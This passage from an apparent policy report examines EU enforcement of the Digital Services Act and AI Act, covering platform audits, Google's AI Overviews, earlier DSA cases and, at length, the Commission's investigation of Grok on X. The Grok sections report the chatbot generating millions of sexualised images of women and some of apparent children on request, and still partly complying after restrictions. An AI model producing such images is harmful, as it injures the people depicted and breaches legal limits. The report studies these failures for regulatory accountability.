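| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG audits platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works. The three categories in the figures add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG appears to have left out the conclusions that auditors withheld.

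That omission could make audit results look better without any real improvement. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions in the first year, of which 72 are positive, 17 are positive with comments and 11 are negative. The next year, they withhold 5 of the negative conclusions and change nothing else. Of the remaining 95, the negative share falls from 11% to about 6%, and the positive share rises from 72% to about 76%.

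This happened at X, where BDO withheld its conclusions on both risk duties for which FTI had given negative ones. X alone cannot explain the whole change, and some companies have probably improved. KPMG itself notes that the Commission's investigations still limit the overall opinions. A fairer comparison would list withheld conclusions as a fourth category and follow each duty from year to year.

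Other reviews are of little help on generative AI because they focus on different duties. The detailed findings in Zornetta (2026) concern transparency reports, platforms' explanations for removing content, and the staff who moderate it. These duties are easier to compare because companies must publish specific information. No equivalent rule requires a platform to list its generative features or publish their failure rates.

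Gjorgjiev (2026) expects the third round to also cover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation for the platforms that have joined it. In 2025, five of the seven platforms that had joined the hate speech code included results for it in their audit reports. TikTok did not, and X did not report on each commitment separately.

Regulators could fill some of the gaps because they receive the unredacted reports. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, published its second report on recurring systemic risks in July, in cooperation with the Commission. In a future edition, the Board could state how many services had assessed a generative feature before launch and how many auditors had tested one. These figures would reveal no trade secrets and would show whether the public reports leave out testing because it was redacted or because it wasn't done.

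### Google Search and AI Overviews

In the first round of audits, EY recommended that Google adopt a clearer internal policy for recognising new features that need an assessment before launch. Platforms have to make this judgement about AI features. Albert objects that the auditors who gave this advice asked for better policies and staff training but did not say whether any particular launch should have led to an assessment.

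The question became more pressing in March 2025, when Google began showing AI Overviews, its AI-written answers, above search results in several EU countries. The first-round audits were published in late 2024, too early to show how Google applied EY's advice to that launch. None of the reviews discussed here compares Google's DSA reports with what it publishes about its Gemini models. It is therefore unclear whether Google's search team used the model tests in its risk assessment, or whether the model's developers considered its effects on search users.

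AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it is using Article 40(4) of the DSA, which gives vetted researchers a right to platform data.

This approach has an advantage over the first audits because it concerns a measurable effect on the public. An auditor can confirm that Google held meetings about media pluralism and wrote down its conclusions, but still not know whether newspapers lost readers. Researchers with the right data could estimate how many readers the newspapers lost.

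The comparison is difficult, though, because Google does not show AI Overviews at random, so searches with them may differ from searches without them. For example, someone who asks for the boiling point of water would rarely have clicked on a news article anyway. Researchers would need to compare similar searches, or use data from a period when Google showed the overviews to some users and not to others. Only Google has complete records of what it displayed and what people clicked.

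Even a clear result would cover only one risk of one feature. Measuring how often the answers are wrong about an election or a medicine would require separate tests. But the result could give Google's next auditor outside evidence, which was scarce in the first round, to compare with the company's own account.

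## What have regulators done so far?

The Commission has used the DSA against several designated services, and its investigation of Grok on X is the main case about a generative AI model. It opened the investigation in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by early December. Under the AI Act, it has publicly done no more than ask model providers for information.

### Grok on X

xAI released Grok in November 2023, and X began building it into the platform in 2024. PPC Land reports that X made Grok free for all users in December 2024, with image generation among its functions. Grok also has its own public account on X. Users can ask the account to alter a photo, and it posts the result where anyone can see it.

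In September 2025, well before the image scandal, the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok that covered, among other things, antisemitic posts the chatbot had generated that summer.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before that, and posted over 4.4 million in the nine days after.

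#### How researchers estimated the scale

The Times ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images. One identified images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. Journalists checked a selection by hand. The Times conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which gave an estimate of more than 23,000 in total. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error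 alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier research on X, and a court dismissed the case, so neither side is neutral about the other. But the Times used a different method and also arrived at a figure in the millions. A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covered more than 20,000 images. People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of them, and people who looked 18 or younger appeared in 2%. The 2% figure is four times the Center's share of sexualised images of children, probably because AI Forensics also counted non-sexual images of young people.

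None of these studies measured how many images were illegal. The Center counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and nobody could check whether the people shown had consented. Vergnolle cites a figure of 23,000 child sexual abuse images, but this is the Center's estimate for sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

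#### X's response

On 8 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. About a week later, X said nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, and BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*, citing Politico, reports that they did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant either. X was also slow to remove existing images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct web address.

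The DSA's strictest rules apply to X as a designated service and probably do not cover the separate app, which works without X. Indicator cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images, as saying that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

#### The investigation of 26 January

Earlier in January, the Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X*. The Commission opened the formal investigation on 26 January. DW's *Can the EU take on Musk over AI 'undressing' feature?* (2026) cites a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the Commission president's office had delayed the investigation during a tariff dispute with the United States over Greenland.

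IT-Online reproduces most of the Commission's announcement. The Commission is examining whether X:

- diligently assessed the systemic risks of putting Grok into its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being
- took adequate measures against those risks
- sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching any Grok function with a critical impact on X's risks

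If the Commission proves these failures, X will have breached Articles 34, 35 and 42 of the DSA. While the case is open, national regulators lose their DSA powers over the same suspected breaches, although Ireland's regulator is assisting the Commission.

The third duty may be the hardest to apply. The Commission has to show that a critical impact was likely when X launched each function, which is harder than showing that it happened later. X could point out that Grok had been making images on the platform for a year without an episode on this scale, and that the surge followed a single post by Musk. But Kroet dates the popularity of "undressing" apps to 2017, and X acknowledged in its own risk assessment that AI tools increased the risk of gender-based violence. X therefore had reason to expect that people would misuse an image editor added to a large social network.

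The restrictions X introduced in January could count in its favor because it acted within weeks, but they could also count against it because they show that it could have limited these requests before launch.

The case for treating Grok as a DSA problem is also stronger because the model is built into a platform. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok made far more images in a single day and posted them on a network where the victims, their friends and their colleagues might see them.

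Another dispute concerns who provides X. The Commission's announcement describes Grok as a tool developed by "the provider of X", and so treats X and xAI as parts of one company. X.AI Holdings, the parent company, is challenging that approach in its appeal against an earlier fine. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its argument that the DSA does not allow the Commission to treat every company connected by ownership as the provider of a service. If the court agrees, the Grok case could continue, because the Commission can still examine Grok as a function of X. But the Commission might find it harder to hold the parent company responsible for xAI's decisions, such as how to train the model.

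#### The Grok-based recommender

On the same day, the Commission extended the case it opened against X in December 2023 to cover a new recommender system based on Grok. X published the system's code on 20 January. According to PPC Land, the system replaces hand-written ranking rules with predictions learned from data, and relies more on users' reports than on detailed rules about toxic posts.

In this role, Grok chooses which posts people see and does not write or draw anything. An auditor would therefore need to set up test accounts with different interests and record what the system showed each one over several weeks. Asking Grok for forbidden images would reveal nothing about the risk. The Commission's findings on TikTok's recommender, from later in 2026, give some idea of what the Commission would look for.

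#### The state of the case

Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026 that the outcome was still open, more than ten months after the Commission promised to treat the case as a priority. The Commission had warned that it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful changes, but X's partial restrictions probably made such measures less likely.

Ten months is not long for a DSA case. The Commission took almost two years to fine X in its first case, and more than two and a half years to reach even preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Vergnolle argues that the Grok case matters for the whole law, because if the Commission cannot enforce it over child sexual abuse images, it is unlikely to succeed with more contested harms such as disinformation. This is slightly unfair to the Commission, because although making such images is clearly illegal, the case is about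 whether X assessed and reduced its risks properly, which is much more open to argument.

### Why did the Commission use the DSA and not the AI Act?

In January 2026, the Commission could do very little under the AI Act. The duties for model providers already applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until August. The Act's list of banned practices did not include sexual deepfakes. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who co-leads its work on AI, told Politico that negotiators had not anticipated how quickly these deepfakes would spread.

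The DSA had none of these problems. The Commission had designated X in 2023 and already had staff working on a case against it. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by DW, says the DSA also has the advantage of covering broad categories of risk instead of particular technologies. It could therefore apply to a feature that did not exist when lawmakers wrote the law.

Even before August 2026, the AI Office could have gathered useful evidence under the AI Act. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, so the Office could have compared xAI's model report and any incident reports with what happened on X. But the Office could not yet have fined xAI, and the deadline for compliance depends on which version of Grok made the images. Article 111 of the AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

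Since August, the AI Office has been able to test Grok separately from X, which the DSA investigation may not achieve. If Grok refused to undress people in images even without X's filters, the fault would lie mainly in how X had deployed it. If it complied, every other product built on Grok would have the same weakness. xAI could still object that these images are not a systemic risk as the AI Act defines the term.

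The AI Office also supervises Grok's separate app and website, because the same group makes both the model and the product. The rules it can enforce there were of limited use against sexual images until December.

#### The ban on AI tools for sexual images

In May 2026, lawmakers agreed to ban AI tools for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

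The ban makes a case easier to prove in one respect. Under the DSA, the Commission has to show that a platform assessed its risks badly or took inadequate measures, whereas under the ban it can start by asking a chatbot for the forbidden images and counting how often it makes them. If the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, the case then depends on whether the provider had reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or people report.

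The ban treats companies and users differently. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the provision that a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A company that used Grok only to write advertisements would therefore not break the ban just because Grok could also undress people.

The ban would not have covered all of last winter's images, even if it had applied then. It is limited to realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the AI Omnibus expressly excludes partly nude images that show neither. A fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini would usually be outside the ban, even if she found it humiliating. Bikinis were among the most common requests, though nobody has published a count that separates such pictures from nude ones. The rule for children relies on an existing EU directive,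 whose definition also centres on sexual organs and sexually explicit conduct, so some of the 23,000 images might fall outside it as well.

The DSA has no such limit. It requires platforms to assess gender-based violence and harm to well-being, and a million fake bikini pictures can cause both. For X, the DSA therefore covers more of the harm than the new ban.

Anyone who tests a chatbot by asking it for child sexual abuse images could be committing a crime. The AI Omnibus mentions red-teaming and evaluation as legitimate uses, but only where national law provides a defence and the purpose is to check compliance with the ban. An auditor checking a platform's compliance with the DSA does not clearly qualify, and should get legal advice in the country where the tests take place.

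Enforcement has barely begun. On 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites for undressing people in photos were still accessible in the EU. This early result shows little about how well the ban will work. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

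Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing the existing ones. This objection is fair for X, where the DSA already applied, but weaker for Grok's separate app and small undressing sites, which are not subject to platform audits or a duty to assess systemic risks.

### Earlier DSA cases, and what the auditors had found

Before the Grok investigation, the Commission had already used the DSA to ask about AI and about a feature launched without a risk assessment. In most of the cases below, the yearly audit either came too late or reached no conclusion on the duty in question.

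#### The questions about generative AI in 2024

On 14 March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X how they were managing the risks of generative AI. With European elections due in June, it was particularly interested in false answers from chatbots, deepfakes that spread widely, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters.

The Commission was not satisfied with Microsoft's reply about Bing. On 17 May, it sent a second, legally binding request for internal documents on Copilot in Bing and Bing's image generator, and gave Microsoft ten days to reply. It said it suspected that Bing might have breached the DSA.

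The two requests had different legal force. Under Article 67 of the DSA, the Commission can send a "simple" request or adopt a formal decision requiring an answer. It can fine a company for a misleading answer to either one, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it has adopted a decision.

The Commission did not open formal proceedings against Bing that year. A few months after the request, Bing's first auditor reported no negative conclusion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's unproven suspicion does not show that the auditor was wrong, but Albert's review describes no test of either feature.

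#### TikTok Lite

The TikTok Lite case is the closest precedent for the pre-launch part of the Grok investigation. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain with a reward scheme. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission worried that the scheme would be addictive, especially for children.

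TikTok had not sent the Commission a risk assessment before the launch. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to order TikTok to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August, TikTok committed to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round this commitment, and the Commission made the commitment binding.

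This took about three and a half months, which shows how quickly the pre-launch duty can work. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had become addicted. But the scheme was new, had reached only two countries and was easy to remove. Grok had been part of X for more than a year and now also runs the recommender system, so X would find Grok much harder to remove.

TikTok's first audit report was not due until late August, too late for an auditor to have caught the problem. TikTok settled the case with a commitment, so the Commission never ruled on what counts as a "critical" impact, and X can still contest the meaning of that word.

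#### The €120 million fine on X

The Commission fined X on 5 December 2025 after finding that X's blue checkmarks deceived users about which accounts it had verified, that its advertisement archive was inadequate, and that it did not give researchers proper access to public data. The fine did not concern Grok or systemic risks.

The last of these findings confirmed the Commission's preliminary view of July 2024, which FTI had contradicted a month later in X's first audit.

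X.AI Holdings has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend its decision in court. The court's definition of a provider could affect the Grok investigation. The judgment will not settle what a good risk assessment looks like, because the fine did not concern risk assessment.

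#### Findings against Temu, TikTok and Meta in 2026

Several decisions and preliminary findings in 2026 concern risk assessments. A preliminary finding is the Commission's provisional view, and the company can reply before any final decision.

*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes two Commission cases about platforms' risk assessments. The Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service, including whether its recommender promoted illegal products. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary", because Meta had not given enough weight to outside evidence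 of how many children that age use the services.

TikTok received two preliminary findings about its design. In February, the Commission objected to features such as infinite scrolling, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). The second finding, on 5 November, concerned TikTok's recommender system. The Commission, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), said the system treats watching or liking a video about weight loss as a sign of interest and then recommends more of the same. It found that TikTok had neither adequately assessed nor reduced this "rabbit hole" effect, which TikTok also disputes.

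The latest finding is the one most closely related to generative AI. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to properly assess the risk of scam advertisements. One example is advertisements with AI-generated images or videos of public figures who appear to have made money from an investment. Meta had identified the risk of scams, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through four yearly risk assessments.

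Scammers may have made those images with any company's tools, so the case does not depend on Meta's own AI models. It suggests that a risk assessment must do more than state that scammers may use AI, because the Commission expects Meta to study the tactics they use repeatedly. X's risk assessments, which never mentioned Grok, would fall well short of that standard.

#### Had the audits caught these faults?

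| Case | What the Commission objected to | Result by early December 2026 | What the audit had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Launch without a risk assessment | Scheme withdrawn in August 2024 | Nothing, as the first report was not yet due |
| X | Checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' access | €120 million fine, under appeal | FTI accepted X's access for researchers |
| Temu | Generic risk assessment | €200 million fine | Nothing, as the Commission reached its preliminary view before the first report was due |
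| TikTok | Addictive design and rabbit holes | Preliminary findings | No conclusion on systemic risks in the first round |
| Facebook and Instagram | Children under 13 and scam advertisements | Preliminary findings | No conclusion on systemic risks in the first round |
| X | Grok | Under investigation | FTI told X to assess every part of the platform; BDO gave no conclusion |

Only FTI's advice about X pointed to the fault before the Commission opened its case, and X declined to follow it.

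When auditors withhold conclusions during an investigation, readers can go years without an assessment, as happened with TikTok and Meta. The Commission had opened both cases by April 2024, which is probably why the companies' auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risks that summer. The Commission did not publish its preliminary views on rabbit holes and scam advertisements until November and December 2026, so readers of those first audit reports had neither an independent opinion nor the Commission's view for more than two years.

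An auditor could have noticed the problem with Meta's scam advertisements without access to an AI model, because comparing one year's risk assessment with the next would have shown that the risk was not falling. The Commission says its evidence included outside research, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It does not list the audits among these sources.

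### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used its new enforcement powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, when it formally asked providers of general-purpose AI models for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, discusses the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects results.

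In his view, the AI Office by this point expects a provider to have checked whether its model counts as a general-purpose model and whether it has systemic risk, written the required documentation, and appointed a representative in the EU. It also expects the provider to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

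The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company familiar with the DSA. Under the DSA, a company cannot be fined for failing to answer a simple request. Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and formal decisions. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. On the wording of the Act, a provider would therefore be unwise to ignore a request just because it is titled "simple". The AI Office may have chosen the title to signal that it was not yet accusing anyone.

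Through these requests, the AI Office learns what providers say about their models. To verify the answers, it would have to check them against other evidence or test the models itself, and it has limited capacity to do so. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the unit responsible had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. Around 25 models were over the systemic risk threshold in 2025, so even if all 36 staff did only evaluations, there would be about 1.4 people per model. Since August, the AI Office has also had to supervise AI systems in designated services.

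According to Mätzler, the AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The reporting channel could help a platform whose supplier refuses to hand over required documentation. Whistleblowers could reveal problems that no questionnaire would, such as a safety team with only two or three people. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

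By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluation under Article 92 or any case in which it had used both laws on the same model. Grok is the obvious candidate, because the DSA staff are already investigating what X did with it and the AI Office could examine the model and the separate app. But the AI Office would probably have to send X its own request for documents on Grok because of the limits on sharing evidence. X's duty to preserve those documents ends on 31 December 2026 unless the Commission extends it.
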